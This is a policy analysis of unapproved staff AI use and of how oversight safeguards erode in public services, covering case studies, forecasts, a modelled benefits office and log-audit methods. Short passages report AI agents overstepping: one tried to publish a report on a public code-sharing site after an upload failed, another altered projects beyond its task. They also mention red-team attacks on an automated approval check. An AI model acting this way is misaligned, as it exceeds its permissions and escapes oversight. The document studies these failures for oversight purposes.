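Staff who can't change a setting can still take their work to a different tool. Unapproved AI use, or shadow AI, means using AI tools or accounts for work without the institution's authorisation. Published estimates of how many people do this range from a small minority to nearly everyone.

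In the largest academic survey, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting company information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used a higher figure, 71%, in a September 2026 post. The figure appears to come from a survey Microsoft published in October 2025, in which 71% of British employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Appearing on a government website doesn't make the figure more reliable, and Microsoft benefits if employers find it alarming because it sells an approved alternative.

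*White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two more surveys. In one from MIT, employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work. In the other, WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, asked whether staff knew the rules.

| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | University and consultancy | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including people not in work | Employees who had used AI against company policy | Almost half |
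| Microsoft | Seller of AI tools | About 2,000 employees in the UK | Employees who had ever used an unapproved consumer tool | 71% |
| MIT | University | Companies | Companies where employees used personal accounts | Over 90% |
| WalkMe | Seller of workplace software | 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries | Workers who did not know which tools their employer had approved | 34% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 600 use AI at work. Of those 600, 300 have used an unapproved tool at least once, and 100 did so last month. The firm could truthfully report that 50% of its AI users have used an unapproved tool, that 30% of all staff have, or that 10% of all staff did so last month.

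Counting companies instead of people raises the figure further. If only 5% of employees use a personal account, a company with 50 employees has about a 92% chance of having at least one who does. MIT's figure is therefore compatible with quite a low rate of personal account use among employees.

The results also depend on how the question is worded. *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Microsoft's count would include an employee who openly uses a chatbot that nobody has approved or banned, but Udinmwen's figure would not. WalkMe's result casts doubt on the answers to all these questions, because the third of workers who don't know which tools are approved can't say whether they have used an unapproved one.

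These figures may be too low, because people may hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey, or too high, because people who join online survey panels may be keener on technology than their colleagues. The Melbourne study is probably the best guide because it is large and led by academics, but it covers all kinds of policy breach, not only the use of unapproved tools. It is evidence that breaking AI policies is common, but a particular hospital or police force can't use it to work out how many of its own staff do it.

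### ChatGPT in a child-protection report

In September 2024, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, published an investigation that gives a rare measurement from inside one institution. A child-protection worker had used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court about whether a young child was safe at home. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child.

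The report contained inaccurate personal details and wording unlike the department's usual style. Most disturbingly, it presented a doll as a sign that the parents were giving the child suitable toys, although the department had been told that the father used the doll for sexual purposes. The regulator concluded that the errors did not change what the department or the court decided, but this was due to luck rather than a safeguard.

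The worker had also disclosed sensitive information about the family to OpenAI, a company outside the department's control, by typing it into ChatGPT. This harm would have occurred even if the report had been accurate, and a secure tool could still have made the mistake about the doll.

The department then reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's unit and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in about 100 of them. Its network records showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. This figure did not depend on staff admitting their use, as a survey would, but some of the visits may have been harmless, and the records would miss anyone who used a personal phone.

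The department had general rules on privacy and the use of technology but had given staff no specific guidance on generative AI. The worker's behaviour fits the cost model described earlier, because writing court reports takes a long time, the tool was free, and nobody was checking whether staff used it. The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and a list of similar websites for child-protection staff until November 2026.

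### Copilot at West Midlands Police

In autumn 2025, the authorities in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supplied intelligence about the risk of disorder. Some of that intelligence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI and blamed the mistake on a Google search. In January 2026 he apologised and corrected his evidence, because the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days. The chief inspector of constabulary found that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support the ban more than testing whether it was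 needed.

This was a failure to check AI output at least as much as a case of unapproved use. Many employers supply Copilot, and approving it would not have stopped it from inventing the match. A colleague could have found the error by looking up West Ham's fixtures. The inspector's finding may explain why nobody did, since people usually check a claim less carefully when it supports what they already want to do.

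The false evidence to Parliament had a different cause. Guildford apparently did not know how his staff had produced the intelligence. If staff don't have to record their use of AI, even an honest manager can give a wrong account of it.

### AI drafts in two American courts

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers noticed serious errors in them, including invented quotations. In October, after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, both judges said their staff had used AI.

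In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research, which the judge's policy prohibited. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order about a state law on diversity programmes. Both judges said the drafts went onto the public docket before the usual review.

The New Jersey ban did not stop the intern, but the draft did harm only because the second safeguard failed too. Neals responded by putting the policy in writing. Wingate introduced a second, independent review of drafts and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cited. The printed copies are likely to be the more useful measure, because they would expose an invented case whichever tool produced it, without anyone having to find out whether the clerk had used AI.

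These cases became known because the errors were easy to notice or an opponent had a reason to look, so they are a poor guide to how often unapproved use causes harm.

### Searches run by another agency

Staff can also get round a ban by asking someone it doesn't cover. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, restricted it in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in both cities had since asked other agencies to run searches for them.

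Police in Leander, a smaller city nearby, gave Austin officers the results of at least 13 searches. San Francisco police made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. These numbers are small for a period of several years, but they include only the requests that reporters or the departments could find.

The officers never logged in to a banned system, so an audit of their own department's software would not show the search. It would appear in the other agency's log, under the name of an officer who was allowed to run it. An auditor looking for such requests would have to read emails and messages between the agencies, or ask the other agency which searches it had run for outsiders. A city could also extend its ban to stop officers from using matches they receive from elsewhere.

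### Banning tools or supplying them

Many employers respond to unapproved AI use with a ban. According to WalkMe, 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for unapproved use, but only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy. The threat of discipline may therefore deter few workers.

American police often have no rule on unapproved AI unless their own department has written one. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, looked for statewide rules on its use in policing and found none, but did find internal rules at two state police agencies. The Washington State Patrol prohibits AI on its devices unless it has authorised the application. The Illinois State Police prohibits staff from entering criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system.

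Software can enforce Washington's rule, but because the rule is about the agency's devices, it may not cover an officer's own phone. The Illinois rule applies wherever an officer takes the information, but the agency can't easily see when someone breaks it. An institution could use both kinds of rule by blocking tools on its own network and telling staff which information must never leave that network.

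Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst quoted by Lichtenberg, says that staff turn to unapproved tools to make up for gaps in the official ones and for unclear rules, which is the argument for supplying an approved tool. His explanation fits the hospital studies, in which nurses worked around scanners that were broken or too far away. It also suggests that a poor official tool won't help much. In WalkMe's survey, 88% of executives thought their employees had adequate tools, but only 21% of workers agreed.

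There is little evidence comparing what staff do before and after they get an approved AI tool. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, reported in January 2026 that the share of AI users with personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their employer had risen from 25% to 62%. This is consistent with people switching when they get an approved tool, and the figures come from observed traffic rather than self-reports.

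But Netskope sells products that control AI use, and its customers may have blocked personal accounts at the same time as they supplied official ones. The number of people using personal accounts may also have grown even though their share fell. This would have happened if the total number of AI users rose by more than about two-thirds over the year. Nearly half of users still had a personal account at the end of the year, so supplying a tool didn't end the practice.

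An institution with several offices could get better evidence by introducing the approved tool in some of them first and measuring each office's traffic to public AI sites before and after. If that traffic falls only in the offices with the new tool, the tool is probably the cause. The institution would also need to ask staff anonymously whether they use these sites on personal phones, because staff who lose access to a site at their desks may switch to their phones.

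## Predicting which AI safeguards will erode

A safeguard erodes when it gradually loses its effect while formally staying in place. This is most likely when the safeguard takes staff time on every case but rarely turns up a problem. The table applies this to the nine common kinds of safeguard. In the last column, "direct" means evidence from AI systems, "analogy" means evidence from older systems, and "conjecture" means reasoning without either kind of evidence.

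| Safeguard | Likeliest departure | What speeds it | Earliest visible sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-tool list | Staff use personal accounts or phones | No approved tool, or a poor one | Traffic to public AI sites | Direct, though surveys disagree about the scale |
| Permission prompt | Staff approve without reading, then grant standing permission | Many harmless prompts, long sessions | Refusals dwindle as a session goes on | Direct and strong |
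| Human sign-off | Staff sign without reviewing | Targets for cases closed | Less time and fewer edits per draft | Direct |
| Corroboration rule | Weak evidence stands in for independent evidence | Few other leads, a vague rule | Case files that cite only the match or a photo line-up | Direct, from police |
| Required reason | Staff enter stock answers | Nobody reads the entries, or specific ones attract criticism | A few entries dominate | Direct, from police |
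| Score threshold | Managers move it | Lost results are visible and avoided errors are not | Complaints about lost results | Direct, but mainly one case |
| Disclosure mark | Managers switch it off | The mark is optional and invites questions | Fewer marked documents while use holds steady | Direct, from police reports |
| Model refusal | Staff reword the request or change tools | The model refuses legitimate work | Similar requests soon after a refusal | Analogy with Flock's word filter |
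| Logging | Records pile up unread | High volume, no named reviewer | A growing backlog of unopened flags | Direct for a few police forces, otherwise conjecture |

Permission prompts will probably erode fastest, since Anthropic's testers began refusing fewer dangerous commands within a single session. A safeguard should last longer if someone else needs what it produces. Judge Wingate's clerks now have to attach printed copies of the cases they cite, and a reviewer will notice if the copies are missing. Few people need the entries in a search form's reason field, so useless entries can go unnoticed for years.

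Safeguards do not always erode. Doctors overrode about the same share of painkiller alerts in 2024 as in 2020. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the conditions under which a safeguard will erode and the evidence that would prove the forecast wrong.

### Six predictions that could fail

The cut-off figures here are judgement calls, but an institution could check each one against its own staff's behaviour.

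1. Required reasons will collapse into stock answers. Within a year of a free-text field going live, the ten most common entries will make up at least a third of the total, unless somebody reads the entries and sends vague ones back. In Norfolk, three entries alone came close to that share. The prediction fails if entries stay varied although nobody reads them.

2. Approvals will become quicker and less careful as volume rises. If the number of requests per person doubles, the median time per approval will fall by at least a quarter, and staff will catch a smaller share of bad requests. A fall in time alone would not be enough, because people also speed up as they learn. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered later questions faster, and those who saw chatbot suggestions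 became slightly more accurate. The prediction fails if staff with twice the load catch the same share of bad requests as before.

3. Managers will relax a threshold that cuts visible results. If a stricter setting halves the results staff see, and mainly protects outsiders, managers will loosen it within a year. British police chiefs took about a month. The prediction fails if most such settings last the year.

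4. A ban without an approved substitute will move AI use out of sight. Traffic from the office network to banned tools will fall at least twice as far, in percentage terms, as the use that staff report anonymously. The prediction fails if the two fall by similar amounts.

5. Standing permissions for agents will accumulate. Staff will grant more of them each month and seldom withdraw any, as Anthropic found with Claude Code users. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" instead, but they wrote their rules before the agent had interrupted them even once. The prediction fails if the same users, followed from their first day, have no more standing permissions after six months than after one.

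6. Staff will accept more AI drafts over the first year even if the drafts do not improve. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied an AI scribe that records consultations and drafts the physician's notes. Compared with their first month, physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep a draft in months 2 to 5 and about 12 points more likely by months 6 to 12. They accepted 80 to 90% of the text unchanged, and this share also grew with experience. The prediction fails if acceptance stays flat, or rises only as far as independent checks show the drafts improving.

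Aslim and colleagues interpret the trend as physicians learning to work with the scribe. Acceptance figures alone cannot show whether physicians have learned to trust good notes or have stopped reading them. The interpretation may still be right, because a physician who was in the room can judge a note quickly.

### Does the older research transfer?

Older research is a better guide to where staff will take shortcuts than to how often or how soon. The pressures it describes existed in benefits offices before generative AI. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) watched staff decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Many staff kept private banks of questions, for instance in Excel, and pasted questions from them into the official system. Toronto's child welfare managers had turned to Excel for similar reasons. But AI differs from a barcode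 scanner in several ways that could change how a safeguard fails.

An AI draft is harder to check than a scanner's report of a match or mismatch, because the draft can be well written and wrong, and finding the error may take as long as doing the work. Safeguards that depend on this checking should therefore erode faster. Gosciak and colleagues asked their caseworkers difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. On questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a chatbot and about 19% of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

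Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with it about as often regardless of its quality. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so the experiment shows that they missed errors when they relied on reading alone. It doesn't show whether they would otherwise have checked the answers. The chatbot's suggestions still raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points, so removing it would also have caused errors.

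Experience with chatbots may not help people catch their errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more, or felt more familiar with them, did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong. But reading an AI-written explanation can help people notice a mistake. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four ways of presenting AI predictions on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. AI-written explanations worked best, and participants recovered from 47.5% of the wrong predictions while following 89.2% of the correct ones. This result may not carry over to benefits drafts, which may omit the fact that matters, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the answer.

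AI safeguards also differ from older ones because staff always have an alternative tool at hand. A caseworker can open a chatbot on a phone, whereas a nurse cannot bring a scanner from home. Bans and refusals should therefore fail sooner than older restrictions did, and the workarounds should leave less trace. An approved tool gives staff less reason to go elsewhere, as Netskope's traffic figures suggest, but the institution has to keep supporting it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles.

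Software updates can strengthen or weaken a safeguard overnight. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's automated check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. An update could also weaken a safeguard by accident. In a small experiment on public-service AI, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that a system's configuration affected which outputs reached human reviewers. If an update stopped the software from sending reviewers the doubtful cases, they could miss more errors even if they were as careful as before.

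Anyone testing the six predictions therefore needs to record the software version. Otherwise, a change in the product could be mistaken for a change in staff behavior.

Agents can also carry out a workaround themselves, which earlier researchers had no reason to consider. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed others. Workarounds should become more common, since an agent can try another route within seconds of a failure. They may also be easier to catch, because software can log or block each of an agent's actions, whereas scanners did not record that a nurse had taped a barcode to a doorjamb.

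### An invented benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office has ten caseworkers. An AI system drafts every decision, a caseworker signs it, and supervisors count the cases each caseworker closes. The forecast depends on these assumptions:

- Each caseworker has six hours a day (360 minutes) for reviewing drafts.
- Checking a draft against the claimant's file takes 12 minutes, and skimming it takes 2.
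- A serious error appears in 5% of drafts. A full check catches 80% of these errors and a skim catches 20%.
- Supervisors ask for 25 cases a day in month 1. Because staff keep meeting the target, they raise it to 45 by month 6 and 60 by month 12.
- Caseworkers always meet the target and fully check as many drafts as they have time for.

The figure for skimming is close to the accuracy of Gosciak's caseworkers when the chatbot was wrong. The other figures are invented, but a tight target is realistic. The Austrian job counsellors Zenkl interviewed for *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* already had too little time for their clients.

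*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the basic constraint, which is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' time. At 12 minutes each, a caseworker can fully check 30 drafts a day. If the target is N, the number of full checks, x, has to satisfy:

12x + 2(N − x) ≤ 360

| Month | Cases closed per caseworker per day | Drafts fully checked | Average minutes per draft | Wrong decisions the office sends out per day |
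|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 (100%) | 12 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 45 | 27 (60%) | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 6 | 17 |

The number of full checks hardly changes over the year, so each caseworker does about as much careful work in month 12 as in month 1. But the office closes more than twice as many cases and issues nearly seven times as many wrong decisions. Supervisors who count only closed cases would conclude that the office had improved.

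An office that judges human sign-off by its pilot or first month will probably overestimate how well it works later. In the Colorado study, eight adjudicators tried an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers. All eight said it was important to edit the drafts, and the tool saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they had no backlog to clear, and the trial itself may have made them more careful. Senior staff compared questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the office had originally sent, and preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%.

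By month 6, caseworkers have to choose which drafts to skim, and they will probably choose the ones that look simple. Those drafts are not safe to skim, because wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions in Gosciak's experiment. The choice still makes some sense, because Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* that language models could help track progress in child welfare cases but failed where the case called for a social worker's judgement.

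By month 12, habit could make things worse than the table suggests. In the model described earlier, a full check takes 10 minutes longer than a skim and, in 3% of drafts, finds an error the skim would have missed. Suppose a caseworker considers a wrong decision as bad as five hours of extra work. Avoiding a 3% chance of one is then worth 9 minutes. Supervisors also review the event log for one signed decision in 200 to see whether the caseworker opened the claimant's file. Being caught skimming, whether or not the draft was wrong, would feel as bad as losing an eight-hour day, so avoiding that risk is worth another 2.4 minutes. The total benefit is 11.4 minutes, slightly more than the 10 extra minutes the check takes.

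But most claimants who receive a wrong decision may never appeal, and the caseworker may not hear about those who do. If the caseworker starts to believe that errors are half as common as they are, the total falls to 6.9 minutes, and a full check no longer seems worthwhile even on a quiet day. If all ten caseworkers reach this point, the office sends out 24 wrong decisions a day. The forecast for month 12 is therefore between 17 and 24 wrong decisions a day.

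At that stage, caseworkers are answerable for decisions that the AI effectively makes. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) call this "accountability-authority asymmetry" in *From Tool to Agent*. They interviewed 16 American workers, including bank staff who had to explain to customers why software had refused a loan. In the benefits office, an early sign would be a caseworker who cannot tell a claimant why the office refused the claim.

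Experience might instead improve the caseworkers' judgement, since experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often than beginners do. If caseworkers learned over a year to catch half of the errors by skimming, the office would send out about 11 wrong decisions a day in month 12. The forecast is completely wrong if caseworkers close 60 cases a day and an independent re-check still finds that only about 1% of signed decisions are wrong, as in month 1.

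### Design changes that should reduce workarounds

The most promising change is to make checking quicker. Suppose every statement in a draft linked to the page of the file that supports it, and this cut a full check from 12 minutes to 5. A caseworker could then check all 60 drafts in 300 minutes, and the office would send out 6 wrong decisions a day instead of 17. A full check would take only 3 minutes longer than a skim, so even a caseworker who underestimated the error rate by half would have good reason to do one.

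A better AI system would help less. If the error rate fell to 2.5% and caseworkers still fully checked 24 drafts each, the office would send out about 8 wrong decisions a day. But with fewer errors to find, a full check would be worth only 6.9 minutes, so caseworkers might stop doing it. If they did, wrong decisions would rise to 12 a day.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a more general version of this result. In its model, people who correctly weigh the effort of checking against the harm from errors let through the same rate of errors however accurate the AI is, until it becomes so accurate that checking is not worthwhile. Greater accuracy saves them time, while easier checking reduces the errors they miss. Lijo has not tested that prediction, but did test what happens when a reviewer trusts a draft too much, using an AI model as the reviewer. When told that errors were ten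 times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

Links to the source may not be enough to keep people checking AI-written text. The AI scribe in Aslim's study lets physicians select a passage and see the matching part of the conversation, yet they accepted more text unchanged as they gained experience. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether quotations from the official policy make caseworkers more accurate.

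Anthropic's planted-command study directly supports replacing most prompts with an automated check. But fewer prompts do not guarantee closer attention. In Yan's trial, people who wrote their own rules let through more overreach than those who approved every action. They also saved little time (129 seconds in total, compared with 142), because writing the rules used up much of the time they gained.

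Yan's participants wrote only 16 "never" rules, but these blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to decide. An institution could set such rules itself for actions it would always refuse, and keep prompts for those that need judgement. It could also run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, although Anthropic warns that each new capability then needs configuring. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide where to look closely, but they did not test this.

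The benefits office could reduce prompts by requiring fewer signatures. Suppose half of the 60 drafts award the full amount claimed, and the office stops requiring signatures on those. Checking the other 30 would take 360 minutes. Wrong refusals and reductions would fall from about 8 a day to 3, but about 15 wrong awards would go out unchecked. The total number of wrong decisions would hardly change, but fewer people would wrongly lose money they need immediately. Some people who were wrongly awarded money might have to repay it later.

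A quick, authorised way to reject a draft should also help. If correcting a decision takes 20 minutes and does not count towards the target, a caseworker who finds an error falls behind. The office could let caseworkers send the draft to a specialist with one click and count the case as handled. The annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues supports this, although its participants had no caseload. But caseworkers might use the button to get rid of difficult cases, so supervisors would need to check a sample of the drafts they send back.

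Targets have to leave time for the check. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion changes more than an examiner's time allowance, but the pattern matches the cost model's prediction. With a target of 30, the benefits office would send out 3 wrong decisions a day but need 20 caseworkers to close 600 cases. If it first cut the check to 5 minutes, it could set the target as high as 72 without forcing anyone to skim.

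## Finding erosion in system logs

If the supervisors in the invented benefits office counted only closed cases, they would think the office was improving. If the software also logged how long caseworkers kept each draft open, they would see the average fall from 12 minutes to 6 over the year. Using logs to detect erosion takes little extra work because the software collects them anyway. But logs record clicks and times, not attention or motives, so every measure taken from them has innocent explanations that somebody needs to check before anyone blames staff.

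### Who holds the records

Several organisations usually hold part of the record. The AI provider may keep the requests its model receives, the answers it gives and the version that produced them. Anthropic, for example, can measure how often Claude Code users approve permission prompts, but the users' employers may not have an equivalent figure. The vendor of a product usually keeps its log and lets the institution download some or all of it. The institution has the case files, rotas and caseloads that an auditor needs to interpret the log.

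A single product's records can also be in several places. Police can use Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, in three of the company's applications. One report lists use across all three, but the more detailed user audit trail covers only one, according to Axon. An auditor who relied on that trail alone could conclude that officers hardly used the tool when they were using it heavily elsewhere.

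Outsiders can get some records through public-records laws. For Flock's licence plate cameras, a department's log of its own searches shows the operator and the plate, but its log of searches by other agencies hides both. Have I Been Flocked also describes a separate record of administrative changes, such as new users and sharing agreements. Departments usually release their current settings as screenshots, because no downloadable file contains them. Some departments have told requesters that they did not know where their audit logs were, despite having had audit policies for some time. This suggests that nobody there was reading the logs.

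### What an event log has to contain

An auditor looking for erosion needs at least seven things from the log.

| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for what, when and on which case, including requests the software blocked |
| What the operator saw | The draft, score or prompt as it appeared on the screen |
| Time open | When the item appeared and when the operator acted on it |
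| Decision | Whether the operator approved, rejected, overrode or sent back the item |
| Edits | The original text and the final text |
| Reason | The operator's own words or menu choice |
| Settings in force | Thresholds, required steps, permissions and the software version |

Ordinary logs often hold limited detail. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024) describes an open-source tool that searches logs for possible workarounds. It uses six columns: the case, the activity, the person, the start time, the end time, and the time of entry into the system. An investigator could use these to find a signature made seconds after a draft appeared, but not to tell whether the draft was 50 words long or 5,000.

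Blocked requests can reveal workarounds, though they are easy to overlook. A department can stop officers from using Draft One for certain types of incident, and the log records the incident type each time an officer requests a draft. Axon's guide notes that an auditor can therefore see when an officer is blocked, changes the incident type and then gets a draft. The officer may be evading the restriction or correcting a wrong menu choice, and the case file should show which.

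The same log omits any extra details that officers dictate or type for the AI to include in the first draft. The software does not store these details and records only that the officer supplied some. If a false statement appears in the draft but not in the camera recording, an auditor cannot tell whether the officer or the AI introduced it.

### Decision time

The simplest measure compares the time an operator took to approve an item with the time needed to read it. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word report takes two and a half minutes to read. An operator who approves it within 30 seconds has had time to read about 120 words, a fifth of the report. If operators approved 180 out of 500 such reports within 30 seconds, they approved at least 36% without reading them in full.

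The number of reports approved without careful reading could be much higher than the logs show, because an officer who keeps a report open for ten minutes may be away from the desk. For the same reason, the share of very fast approvals is a better measure than the average time. If an officer signs nine reports after 20 seconds each and leaves a tenth open for an hour, the average is more than six minutes, which looks like careful reading.

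The 36% is a minimum only if the recorded time includes every chance the supervisor had to read the report. A supervisor may have read it on paper or in another window, or may have reopened it to approve one small correction. Before reporting the figure as a failure, auditors should find out when the timing starts and ask a few of the fastest approvers how they work.

### Edits to AI drafts

Another sign of review is how much operators change the AI's drafts. The basic measure is the number of words changed divided by the number in the draft, so changing 30 words of a 600-word draft gives 5%. A low figure may mean that the drafts are good. The physicians who kept most of the AI scribe's text, for example, may have had little to correct.

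An independent check of the same drafts helps to show whether operators make few edits because the drafts are good or because their review is poor. Suppose checkers find errors in 20 of 100 drafts, but operators edited only five of the 100. Even if all five edits fixed an error, at least 15 faulty drafts went out uncorrected.

Edit percentages are less useful where the institution sets a minimum. Departments that use Draft One can require officers to change 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, and the software counts a moved word as a change. Every report could meet the minimum without any factual corrections, so someone still has to compare a sample of drafts with the final reports.

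That comparison requires the original draft. Axon now lets American departments keep it, but the setting is off by default. The software saves only the first version, without the errors it inserted for the officer to find. An auditor who compared this version with the submitted report would see the overall changes, but not when they were made or whether the officer had made a mistake and then fixed it.

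### Stock reasons and copied text

Entropy, a measure from information theory, shows how varied a set of reasons is. The formula is:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the share of entries that give a particular reason, and the sum covers every reason in the log. If ten reasons are used equally often, H is 3.32 bits. If one reason accounts for 91% of entries and nine others for 1% each, H falls to 0.72 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common reasons that would produce the same variety, which is 10 for the first log and about 1.6 for the second.

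Spelling variants can inflate the score. If every officer wrote "investigation" but they used four spellings equally often, the log would score 2 bits instead of 0, so an auditor should merge the variants first. Small samples limit the score. An officer who made five searches can't score above 2.32 bits, even with a different reason each time.

Low entropy can have an innocent explanation, since a squad that deals only with stolen cars will mostly enter "stolen vehicle". Comparing a team with its own past is usually fairer than comparing it with other teams. A sudden change may also come from a new form, because a drop-down menu changes the variety of entries without changing why anyone searches. High entropy shows only that the entered reasons vary, and they may still be false.

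For longer entries, an auditor can instead measure the share that contain the same passage. If caseworkers write 400 justifications in a month and 120 contain an identical run of 30 words, the share is 30%. Some of that text may come from an approved template or a standard legal phrase, so the auditor should remove known templates before counting. Identical text in the remaining entries is most worrying where the facts should differ, as in the English child welfare records that described siblings in the same words.

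### Scores near a threshold and unusual override rates

When staff shape the data to get the result they want, scores can bunch on one side of a threshold. Suppose a benefits office sends every claim with a fraud score of 70 or more to a supervisor. In one month, 130 claims score 60 to 64, 180 score 65 to 69, 60 score 70 to 74, and 110 score 75 to 79. A straight line between the two outer groups predicts about 123 and 117 claims in the middle two. The office therefore has about 57 more claims than expected just below the threshold and 57 fewer just above it, as would happen if caseworkers had moved claims below the threshold.

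The scoring formula can also create bunching by itself. If a single answer is worth many points, as in the Polish questionnaire, some totals will be much more common than others. The office could check whether the same bunching existed before it introduced the threshold. If the log keeps earlier versions of the form, the office could also look for answers that caseworkers changed after they saw the first score.

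Override rates need to be adjusted for the kinds of cases each person handles. Suppose staff in an office override the AI's recommendation in 4% of simple cases and 20% of complex ones. Two officers each handle 200 cases and override the AI in 24 of them, so both have a raw rate of 12%.

| Officer | Simple cases | Complex cases | Overrides expected | Overrides made | Made ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
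| A | 150 | 50 | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| B | 50 | 150 | 32 | 24 | 0.75 |

Officer A overrides 50% more often than expected and Officer B 25% less often, but neither result proves much. In an office of 50 people, about one would be as far above expectation as Officer A by chance alone. The office may also have missed a difference between the cases, like the one between emergency and rheumatology patients in the study of painkiller alerts. The same calculation works for whole sites. A site that stands out may have a faulty data feed that gives its staff more bad recommendations to override.

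### Changed settings and unexpected silence

An auditor should put every settings change on the same timeline as the other measures. Suppose a police department changes its minimum-edit rule from a requirement to a recommendation on 1 March, and the median edit falls from 14% of words in February to 4% in March. The manager's change to the setting is then a more likely cause than 200 officers becoming careless in the same week. Settings can also change for reasons other than a manager trying to weaken a safeguard, such as a vendor's update altering a default or the department testing a new configuration.

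If a product, unlike Draft One, does not log changes to its settings, the institution can save a dated copy of the settings page each month.

A drop in logged use of an approved AI tool can be a warning sign. Suppose an office writes 1,200 letters a month and drafts 1,000 of them with the tool. Six months later it writes 1,180 letters but drafts only 400 with the tool, and each letter takes staff no longer than before. Some staff may have switched to a personal chatbot. Alternatively, they may have made good templates from earlier drafts, or the log may have stopped recording some of the use. Checking network traffic to public AI sites would help distinguish these explanations, though it would miss use on personal phones.

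### Separating drift from noise

All these measures vary from week to week, and managers who react to every rise will waste time on random changes. A control chart sets limits for how far a figure should move by chance alone. Suppose officers sign 400 AI-drafted reports a week, and during a baseline period they signed 20% within 30 seconds. The typical chance variation in the weekly share, measured by its standard deviation, is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the baseline, which here are 14% and 26%.

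A control chart is good at detecting sudden jumps, but erosion is often gradual. A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses that would mean little separately. To detect a rise of 2 points, the department adds half of that to the baseline, which gives a reference value of 21%. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = old total + this week's share − 21, or zero if the result is negative

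It investigates when the total passes 10 points, which is five standard deviations.

| Week | Signed within 30 seconds (%) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 22 | 1 |
| 6 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 23 | 3 |
| 8 | 22 | 4 |
| 9 | 24 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 | 9 |
| 11 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 25 | 16 |

No week reaches the control chart's limit of 26%, but the cumulative sum raises an alarm in week 11. If the share rose by 2 points and stayed there, the cumulative sum would take about 10 weeks on average to detect the rise, and the control chart would take about 44.

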